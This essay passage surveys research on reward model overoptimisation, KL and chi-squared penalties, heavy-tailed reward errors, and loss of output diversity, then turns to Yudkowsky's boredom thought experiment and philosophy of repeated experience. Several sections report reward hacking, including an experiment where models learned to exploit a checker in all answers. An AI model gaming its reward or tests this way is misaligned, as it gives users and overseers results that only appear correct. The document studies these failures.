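The reward model's errors affect how soon selection starts to do harm. Measuring this with people is expensive because every setting needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), OpenAI researchers replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

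The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score closely followed the formula d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula implies that the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

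Larger proxies and more data made the decline less steep, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. Their experiment leaves out another source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

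Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

True quality does not always rise and then fall as selection gets harder. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere has large errors but still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the wrong answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-n must eventually lower true quality, and offers a method for choosing how hard to select.

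In recent experiments, the gold score has sometimes fallen and sometimes levelled off as the proxy score rose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, and tested them on questions from outside the training data. In the medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In the science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the gold scores levelled off, and between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold scores.

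Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions. For their smallest proxies, the best gold score each one reached closely fitted the predicted dependence on M, with an R² of 0.992.

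For best-of-n, K is about log n, so the number of answers worth choosing from grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the benefit grows very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

These results support the part of the fragility argument that rests on Goodhart's law. More data only postpones the problem. But in most of these experiments the models lost some of what they had gained, which is much less than losing nearly everything of value. Gao's formula predicts unlimited losses under unlimited optimisation, but nobody has tested it at that extreme.

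### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty limits rare, bizarre answers much less strictly than best-of-n does. Suppose the starting model gives some answer one time in a billion. Training that raises this to one time in a hundred and changes nothing else adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence. Best-of-2 adds more, 0.19 by the usual formula log n − (n − 1)/n, yet it can at most double the answer's chance.

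Thomas Kwa, who defended modest wishes in the debate about the outcome pump, later studied this weakness with two colleagues. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is **heavy-tailed** if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

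They proved that if rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then has a chance of one in a billion. Raising this chance to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15, as just calculated. Raising the chance of a reward above one million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but requires a divergence of only about 0.0003. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves it almost unchanged, so the reward can rise without limit while the answers get no better.

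The formula for penalised training doesn't work when rewards are heavy-tailed. The sum of p(x)e^(R(x)/β) is then infinite for every β, so no choice of β makes the training safe.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the answers grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under slightly stronger conditions, the same contrast holds for a system that keeps every answer with a reward above some threshold and then raises the threshold. The average true value keeps rising if the errors are light-tailed, but returns to the starting model's average if they are heavy-tailed, because the answers that pass are the ones with enormous errors.

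In this last result, people end up no worse off than without any optimisation, although the name "catastrophic Goodhart" suggests something worse. The explosion of the burning building, by contrast, kills a woman who might have lived. Optimisation can make people worse off in this way only if the largest errors fall on harmful outcomes, which the model rules out by assuming that errors are independent.

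Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling alone. Most of the scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, but the sequence was so improbable that this would add more than 13 to the KL divergence.

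This is reassuring, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The result is also puzzling, because light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues say the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

They give an example in which light-tailed errors do cause trouble. True value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the true value except for middling answers, those with a value between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high score is far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large error than from an excellent answer, so selecting hard for a high score yields middling answers.

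### A stricter penalty

If a KL penalty penalizes rare answers too lightly, engineers could use one that penalizes them more heavily. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the **chi-squared divergence**, which is the average of π(x)/p(x) − 1 over the trained model's answers. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio instead. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, while best-of-2 gives about a third.

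They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the starting policy, and prove a lower bound on how much training increases the true reward. The bound is positive if the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, exceeds √(1 − c²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the trained and starting policies, where c is the correlation. When c is 0.8, √(1 − c²) is 0.6. An engineer who knows the correlation can check this condition without observing the true reward.

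Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a penalty that compares how often the two policies end up in each combination of situation and action. The usual penalty compares only the actions they choose in each situation. Their example is a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

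In that simulation, training without a penalty lowered the true reward from about −73,000 to −599,000. The usual KL penalty gave −73,000, no better than the starting policy, while the new penalty gave −48,000, close to the −43,000 from training on the true reward itself. For a language model that gives single answers, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, and the new penalty's advantage was small. The starting model scored 16.4, training without a penalty 9.2, the KL penalty 16.8 and the chi-squared penalty 16.9. These results are for the best strength of each penalty, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

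### How close current models stay to the starting model

In May 2025, a LessWrong reader asked *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model in modern RL?* The reader had noticed that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre solutions like the pump's, and that language models seldom did. One possible reason was that modern training changes a model's behaviour only a little at a time, so a model that had learned to lead people out through the front door would not blow up the building unless similar strategies had succeeded before. Another reader replied that the penalty for diverging from the base model mostly keeps the sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can still exploit its reward while explaining itself in fluent prose.

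The evidence that the penalty itself prevents over-optimisation is weak. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.1 and found similar exploitation of the reward every time. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction.

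Many developers have now dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the training recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, their recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its weight, β, to zero. Newer safeguards mostly limit the gap between the model being trained and the slightly older version that generated its training examples, so they don't keep the model close to its starting point.

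Lambert says this is because much of today's training uses verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, and these are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. But they are still proxies, because a program can pass its tests without doing what its user wanted. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the share of answers that exploited the checker rose from 5% to 100% during training, and accuracy fell from 93% to zero.

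A penalty does not always help. Ideal penalised training keeps the starting model's relative odds of answers with equal rewards, just as the pump can leave the relative odds of a rescue and a fall unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* notes that this helps only if those odds are better than the ones training would otherwise reach. In another of its experiments, training without a penalty reduced the exploits, but a strong penalty removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

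Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, found that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning tends towards those with the least KL divergence from the starting model, even without a penalty. One reason is that the model learns from its own answers, so training cannot reward an answer that the model never gives. But reinforcement learning has no limit like the one for best-of-n, which always draws from the starting model. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the last step produced, so an answer that was once very rare can become common in stages.

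### Weak wishes and useful ones

Best-of-n with a small n resembles the genies that Yudkowsky classed as not very powerful. The pump's user cannot tell how far a wish will shift the odds, but an engineer who draws 100 answers knows that picking the best one can make no answer more than 100 times as likely, even if the reward model is badly wrong.

The engineer can also study the base distribution by sampling from it. If none of three million answers to typical questions is dangerous, the rate of dangerous answers is very probably below one in a million, which would keep the rate under best-of-100 sampling below one in 10,000. For this to work, the engineer must be able to recognise a dangerous answer, and the questions in use must resemble those in the test, but the reward model need not contain all of human morality. The starting model supplies much of what the reward leaves out, because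 it learned from human writing, in which people seldom propose to rescue someone from a building by blowing it up.

The claim that every wish is unsafe is false for systems that select weakly from a well-tested model. It is harder to dismiss for reinforcement learning without a penalty, where there is no known limit on how much more likely training can make a rare answer. Such training often works well, but engineers have to test the result to know whether it has.

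Weak selection also limits good answers. If the starting model finds a correct proof one time in a million, picking the best of 100 samples will produce a correct proof at most one time in 10,000. Developers who want a system to do what the starting model almost never does have to select more strongly, which removes the limit that made the wish safe.

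## Would a mind without boredom repeat one experience forever?

In the future without boredom, a mind with almost all human values finds something wonderful and then spends the rest of time, in Yudkowsky's words, "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". Nothing terrible happens, unlike in the burning building, where the outcome pump satisfies a wish in a terrible way. People disagree about whether the endless repetition would be bad, and one can also ask whether the mind would really do it.

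About halfway through *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gives his reason in a sentence. Most utility maximisers, he writes, would explore only as much as is efficient and spend most of their time "exploiting the best alternative found so far". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The mind tries to make the total value of its experiences as large as possible.
2. Without boredom, it values an experience as much the hundredth time as the first.
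3. Looking for better experiences uses time and resources that the mind could spend on the best one it knows.
4. As the search goes on, improvements become rarer and smaller, until they no longer repay the cost of looking.
5. From then on, the mind repeats the best experience it has found.

### When a learner should stop exploring

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes the choice any adaptive organism faces between **exploitation**, which is taking actions with known benefits, and **exploration**, which is trying new actions that might be better.

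The usual illustration is a casino with an endless row of slot machines. Each machine has its own fixed payout, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, which a player learns only by pulling the lever once.

If the player's best machine so far pays b dollars, another pull on it brings in b. A new machine pays $5 on average, so trying one costs b − 5 on average. In return, the player may find a better machine to use from then on. The chance of this is (10 − b)/10, and the average improvement when it happens is (10 − b)/2. Trying a new machine is therefore worthwhile only if

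n × (10 − b)²/20 > b − 5,

where n is the number of pulls that will remain afterwards. A player whose best machine pays $9 should try another only if more than 80 pulls will be left.

| Pulls available | Stop after finding a machine that pays about | Machines tried, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9.10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | $9.90 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | $9.99 | 1,000 |

The player is right to stop trying new machines eventually, even though untried ones never run out and some of them certainly pay more. The share of pulls spent exploring falls from a tenth to a thousandth as the time available grows. If payouts also varied from pull to pull, even an optimal player who discounts the future could have bad luck with the better of two machines and abandon it for good.

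Many learning systems follow a cruder rule with the same tendency. *exploration vs exploitation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a learner that acts at random with some probability and otherwise takes the best action it knows. That probability falls as the learner gains experience.

### A hundred moments

Suppose the search is over and the mind has 100 moments to fill. It knows ten experiences, one worth 10 and nine worth 9 each. A mind that simply adds up the value of its moments will fill all 100 with the best experience, for a total of 1,000, because having each experience ten times would give only 910. It would make the same choice however small the gap, even if the other nine were worth 9.99 each.

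Someone who dislikes repetition would score these lives differently. If each repeat of an experience is worth half the time before, 100 repeats of the best one are worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 20. Having each of the ten experiences ten times is worth about 182. The loss from repetition grows with the number of other experiences worth 9:

| Distinct experiences available | Best possible total | Total from repeating the best one | Share of the possible value |
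|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 38 | 20 | 53% |
| 10 | 182 | 20 | 11% |
| 20 | 351 | 20 | 6% |
| 50 | 677 | 20 | 3% |
| 100 | 901 | 20 | 2% |

With only 100 moments, having more experiences to choose from adds nothing. But with a million moments and at least a million experiences, variety would be worth about nine million and repetition still only 20. Compared with nine million, 20 is close to the "almost nothing" of the fragility thesis.

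Halving is a harsh assumption. If each repeat loses only 1% of its value, 100 repeats are worth 634, and the best mixture of the ten experiences is worth 874. The mind without boredom then gets 73% of what was possible, which is disappointing but not catastrophic. Over long periods, however, even a 1% decline matters a great deal, because the total from one experience stays below 1,000 however often the mind repeats it.

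### An attribute that the goal leaves out

The mind in this example maximises a sum that omits one thing people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens in a general model of this situation.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, so once these run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy for their utility that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The machine then gradually changes the world so that the proxy either reaches its highest possible value or grows without limit.

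Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any such proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any level one cares to name:

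- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds under a form of diminishing returns, in which the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Total utility and total resource use must also each be a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and raising an attribute by one unit must always take at least a fixed minimum of resources.

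Their own example is a system that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens if the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

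How far the total value falls depends on how low each attribute can go. If none can drop below zero, the machine ends up with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and well-being. The total is 14.1, compared with 20 for the best possible balance, so the designers lose less than a third of the value even though two of the four things they care about are gone.

Variety in the boredom story also has a minimum, since a mind cannot have fewer than one kind of experience. By the first theorem, the mind will reach this minimum if variety competes with the things it does value, as it does when the mind loses one point for every moment away from the best experience. But the second theorem implies a catastrophe only if life at the minimum is bad enough, and people have to make that judgement themselves.

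Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the theorem depends on the proxy being fixed and the machine being free to change everything. If the machine has to leave the omitted attributes as they are, then with a suitable proxy, every gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility. If people can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, the process converges on the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shape of utility and resources. The mind in the story has neither safeguard, and the first is hard to apply when nobody has a full list of what the proxy omits.

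### Is boredom useful to any agent?

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's essays, objected that nobody needs to build boredom into a machine, because an agent that gets stuck repeating itself tends to miss its goals, so practically any goal-directed system will learn to avoid getting stuck. Human boredom partly works this way. In psychological experiments, it depended on how informative a task was and on what else people could have been doing, and more boredom went with more exploration.

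This preserves variety as a means but doesn't change the end. Tyler's example was a gold-mining machine that would never tire of digging holes but would tire of unprofitable scientific research. Similarly, a mind that values one experience above all others would get bored with failed attempts to improve that experience, but not with the experience itself.

Tyler also argued that an optimiser stops exploring only when it has exhausted the possibilities, and that this was a peculiarity of Yudkowsky's example. The endless row of slot machines is a counterexample. He would be right about a changing world, because a player would have to keep checking machines whose payouts changed. A mind that had to gather energy from many different stars, or deal with rivals, might do varied and inventive work for a very long time, but it would do so to have more of the same experience.

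Yudkowsky anticipates the objection in *Value is Fragile*. He replies that evolution, a crude process, turned behaviour that once served reproduction into feelings that people now have for their own sake. People want a steady supply of novelty even when it serves no further purpose, and he sees no reason to expect the same desire in other minds.

That reply is strong for a hand-coded goal, where nothing becomes an end unless somebody writes it down, but weaker for a goal that arises in training. If evolution could turn exploration from a means into an end, training that often rewards exploration might do the same. The resulting drive to explore might still differ from human boredom. For example, the system might treat a small change of colour as something new.

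Mixing up means and ends can also cause repetition. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a very rewarding goal through an intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward function rewards the intermediate state even slightly, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. The designers' mistake was to reward a step towards the goal as if it were part of the goal, not to forget to value variety.

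### Values that already need variety

The mind in the story lacks only boredom, so it presumably still values learning, friendship and real discovery. Nobody can discover the same thing twice without forgetting it in between. Removing boredom alone may therefore not make the mind repeat one experience forever.

Whether a mind without boredom would keep repeating one experience depends on how much it values new experiences and how many are available. Suppose it has 100 moments to fill and gives a bonus of 2 to any experience that is new to it, because it learns something. A new experience worth 9 then counts for 11, which beats repeating the best one for 10. If ten experiences are available, the mind has each once and then repeats the best for the remaining 90 moments, but if a hundred are available, it never repeats any. With a bonus of only 0.5, a new experience counts for 9.5, so the mind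 repeats the best one from the start.

The mind's other values prevent a loop only if they outweigh the advantage of the best experience, and only while there are new things to learn. The mind might also satisfy those values with little effort and keep repeating the experience. If any new fact counts as a discovery, the mind would only need to work out one more digit of pi during each repetition.

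A defender could reply that "boredom" covers every preference for novelty, including the part of discovery that requires something new. The loop then follows much more easily. But a mind without any such preference lacks a large part of human values, whereas Yudkowsky presents the story as a case where only one thing is missing. His separate case of a mind that has the feeling of discovery without making real discoveries fits a loop better, because a feeling can be repeated exactly.

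### Penalties and randomness

Real training seldom produces a perfect maximiser. Engineers may penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, and models usually choose their words partly at random. Both practices leave some chance that the model will choose an option that scores slightly below the best.

The formula for penalised training shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a model makes a separate choice for each of the 100 moments and starts out equally likely to choose each of the ten experiences. The penalty's weight is β, as before.

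| Penalty β | Share of moments spent on the best experience | Average total if each repeat is worth half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 181 |
| 1 | 23% | 180 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 175 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 20 |

Choosing at random is almost as good here as the best possible plan, which scores 182. This fits the theorem by Marklund and colleagues on fixed objectives. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results.

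How often the best experience repeats depends on the size of β compared with the gap between that experience and its rivals. If the rivals were worth 9.99 instead of 9, a penalty of 0.1 would leave the best experience with only 11% of the moments. The objection therefore works only when the best experience's advantage is small compared with the penalty, and many developers now use no penalty at all.

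A consistent training signal can quickly override a language model's other tendencies. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained language models towards one side of disagreements over cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. When they trained models to imitate answers from the favoured side, a small fraction of the data was enough for the models to choose that side on nearly all new questions.

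The models also became worse at taking the other side when asked to, and the decline was larger with a weaker penalty. In most of the failures, the model could no longer even identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability. Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided on purpose and do not present the results as describing models in public use.

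### Loss of variety in language models

The evidence about ordinary models is better. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked each of 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where randomly paired answers to different questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

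In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly chose a river and, less often, a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 newer models. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but the models also made 36 other comparisons, including to a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the twelve topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers.

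Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize how similarity was measured. Answers to the same question resemble each other even when they express different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs have a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed that threshold two to three times as often, so this resemblance explains only part of the effect. Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same questions would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that the models could still produce at least some of the alternatives.

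Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through successive versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. They generated 16 answers to each question and estimated how many were distinct. The number fell from about 3.4 for the starting model to 1.8 for the fully trained one. Some of this drop was an improvement, because the models had stopped giving a variety of wrong answers, but on most of the tasks they checked, the correct answers also became more alike.

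Story writing is the closest match to the thought experiment about a future without boredom. After training, the number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judging model chose the trained models' stories over the starting model's more than 97% of the time. In one line of models, the vocabulary became much more varied as the content became more uniform.

This suggests how a machine could pick up many human values and miss this one, which Yudkowsky's story does not explain. A reward model usually scores one answer at a time, so it can reflect every quality that a single answer displays and still give no weight to variety across answers. Maximising such a score is like adding up the value of individual moments. Raters who judged a whole book or a month of conversation would be more likely to notice the repetition.

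But maximising a reward did not cause most of the loss in Olmo 3. In the line of models trained to reason at length, learning to imitate answers from two other models removed 62% of the variety. Preference training removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning then restored about 4%. Models that went straight from the starting point to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety, but they were much less reliable and their stories were no better than before. The clearest case of exploitation in these results was in another line of models, where reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original variety on school mathematics by concentrating on the most common correct method.

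Developers can also put variety back into training. A method from Dierking and colleagues lets a developer specify how often each point of view should appear, then maximises reward within that limit. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes methods that favour unusual answers among the good ones, or treat two equally good answers as a tie instead of forcing one to win. Such methods help only if somebody has noticed that variety is missing.

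### Claude's conversations with itself

When two copies of a model talk to each other with no task, they sometimes end up in what looks much more like the loop. Anthropic reported this in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes the model's tests. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the two copies nearly always turned to consciousness and then to gratitude and spiritual themes. The word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average. Many conversations ended in emoji or near silence, and one contained 2,725 copies of a single spiral emoji.

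Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that assigned it a task or role, including harmful ones.

Later studies found that models differ. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. Each model's conversations ended in a characteristic region, though they still varied with the topic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found that several companies' models reach the bliss state in conversations of 60 messages. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, about 55% of that model's conversations with itself ended in a coherent but circular discussion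 of being unable to finish.

These conversations end like the boredom story, but probably for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Claude has a slight tendency towards such subjects, which is too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics but builds up when two copies respond to each other. On this account, the models drift into the state without comparing it with anything else, whereas Yudkowsky's mind searches through possible experiences and chooses the best. It is also unclear whether the models experience anything.

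One variation of Anthropic's tests distinguishes between the two explanations. When the copies of Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. If they had valued that state above everything else, they would have kept talking.

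## Would a future of one repeated experience be worthless?

Suppose the mind without boredom fills the universe with replays of its best experience. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky judges that losing a value like boredom makes the future "null". His earlier essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) made a milder claim, naming boredom, sympathy and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove "most of the expected value" of the future. One reader of that essay saw no reason to avoid becoming "orgasmium", matter arranged only for pleasure, once nobody elsewhere needed help.

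A future of one repeated experience may be worthless, worth much less than it could have been, or as good as any other. The fragility thesis is true only if that future is worthless, or worth so much less than the alternatives that its remaining value hardly matters.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is zero and the best future that people could realistically reach is one. They use gambles to place everything else on the scale. If someone would swap a guaranteed future of one repeated experience for a 60% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, but would refuse at 40%, they value the repeated experience at about a half. Someone who thinks it worthless should accept the gamble even at one chance in a billion.

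### Is the thousandth replay as good as the first?

According to **hedonism**, only pleasant experiences are good for a person and only unpleasant ones are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that in Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. A replay matches the original in both, so on this view a million replays are worth a million times as much as one.

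If a mind really replays a single experience, even the thousandth replay feels like the first. A mind that remembered the other 999 would be having a different experience, one that included the memory and perhaps some weariness. So nobody in this future is bored, and only an outsider who surveyed the whole of it could find it boring.

Minds with different values may also disagree about what counts as repetition. Yudkowsky doesn't want people to get bored with breathing, which they have to repeat, or with thinking, which is always the same activity even when its subjects change. He wants novelty at the levels in between. He also imagines aliens with stricter standards for novelty, who might look at one day of one human life and not bother with the rest of us. A hedonist can ask why our verdict on the loop should count for more than the aliens' verdict on us. Yudkowsky can consistently answer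 that he judges by human values and never expected other minds to share them, but that doesn't answer the hedonist, who is also human and questions his verdict.

### Haydn and the oyster

If only the length and intensity of pleasure matter, a very mild pleasure that lasts long enough is worth more than any human life. The philosopher Roger Crisp wrote a story in 1997 that tests whether people believe this, and BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reprints it. An angel offers a soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, popular and cheerful and die at 77, or the life of an oyster, which feels only a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as the soul likes.

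Many people say they would still choose Haydn. In 1927, the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had compared two similar lives: a long one rich in knowledge, virtue and love, and that of a barely conscious creature that feels slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the creature's life would be worth more if it lasted long enough, though he expected some moralists to find this repugnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists this passage among the forerunners of a famous problem about population.

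A blog post, *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, argues for the same conclusion. It assigns Haydn's life 100,000 units of value a day and the oyster's 0.1. Simple addition favours the oyster after about 77 million years, but the argument does not rely on that. If each of Haydn's days were slightly better and an enormous number of barely good days were added at the end, this stretched life would surely be better than the original. A long enough oyster's life could have a million times as much value as the stretched life, both in total and on average per day, with the value spread more evenly. If that oyster's life is better than the stretched life, it is also better than Haydn's original life.

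In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) answers an argument about populations that has the same structure. He denies that a larger and more equal total is always better, because the change may eliminate the best things in life, such as art, science and deep love. Applied to a single life, this gives a reason to reject the step from the stretched life to the oyster's. Parfit thinks the best adult lives are better than any life, however long, with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. But he also thinks more of a lesser good always makes things better, without any upper limit. A long oyster life can therefore be far worse than Haydn's and still have considerable value.

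The oyster is also an imperfect analogy for the loop, because its pleasure is feeble, while the mind without boredom repeats something superb. Suppose the angel offered endless replays of the happiest hour of Haydn's life. Some people who refused the oyster might accept, since that hour could contain the music and company they thought the oyster lacked. Others would say that an hour is too short for a career or for a friendship that deepens over decades. Endless replays of all 77 years of his life would meet this objection. Yudkowsky does not say how long the repeated experience lasts, though its length affects which objections apply.

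### Tedium and repeatable pleasures

Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that immortality would be unbearable for creatures like us. His example is a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir and remained 42 for 300 years. Everything that could make sense to someone of her character has already happened to her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, explain the argument through two kinds of desire. A conditional desire, such as the desire for pain relief, assumes that one will go on living, while a categorical desire gives one a reason to go on living. Williams thought an immortal would eventually run out of categorical desires.

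John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are endlessly repeatable. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises his reply as saying that people must spread these pleasures out properly over time and not repeat them mechanically. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin mention food, music, sex and prayer, and quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. They add that some projects may never end, because new diseases will need cures and people will write new novels. The philosopher Shelly Kagan is less hopeful, and expects that someone who had seen billions of great works of art would find nothing in the next one that could engage them afresh.

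This dispute is of limited help with the loop. Williams's immortal no longer wants anything, whereas the mind without boredom always wants its experience. Fischer's pleasures stay fresh because other things come between them, but nothing comes between the loop's repetitions. Forgetting might keep the experience fresh instead. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes the suggestion that immortals could renew their desires by forgetting that they had ever satisfied them. If the experience replayed exactly, the mind would remember none of the earlier repetitions.

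Fischer's example of an endless, comfortable life, with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, bears more directly on the loop's value. He agrees that this life lacks love, friendship, achievement and much else that people care about, but he finds it implausible that someone living it would have no reason to prefer it to death. On that view, a narrow, repetitive life is much worse than it could be but still clearly better than nothing.

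### Does running an experience twice make two?

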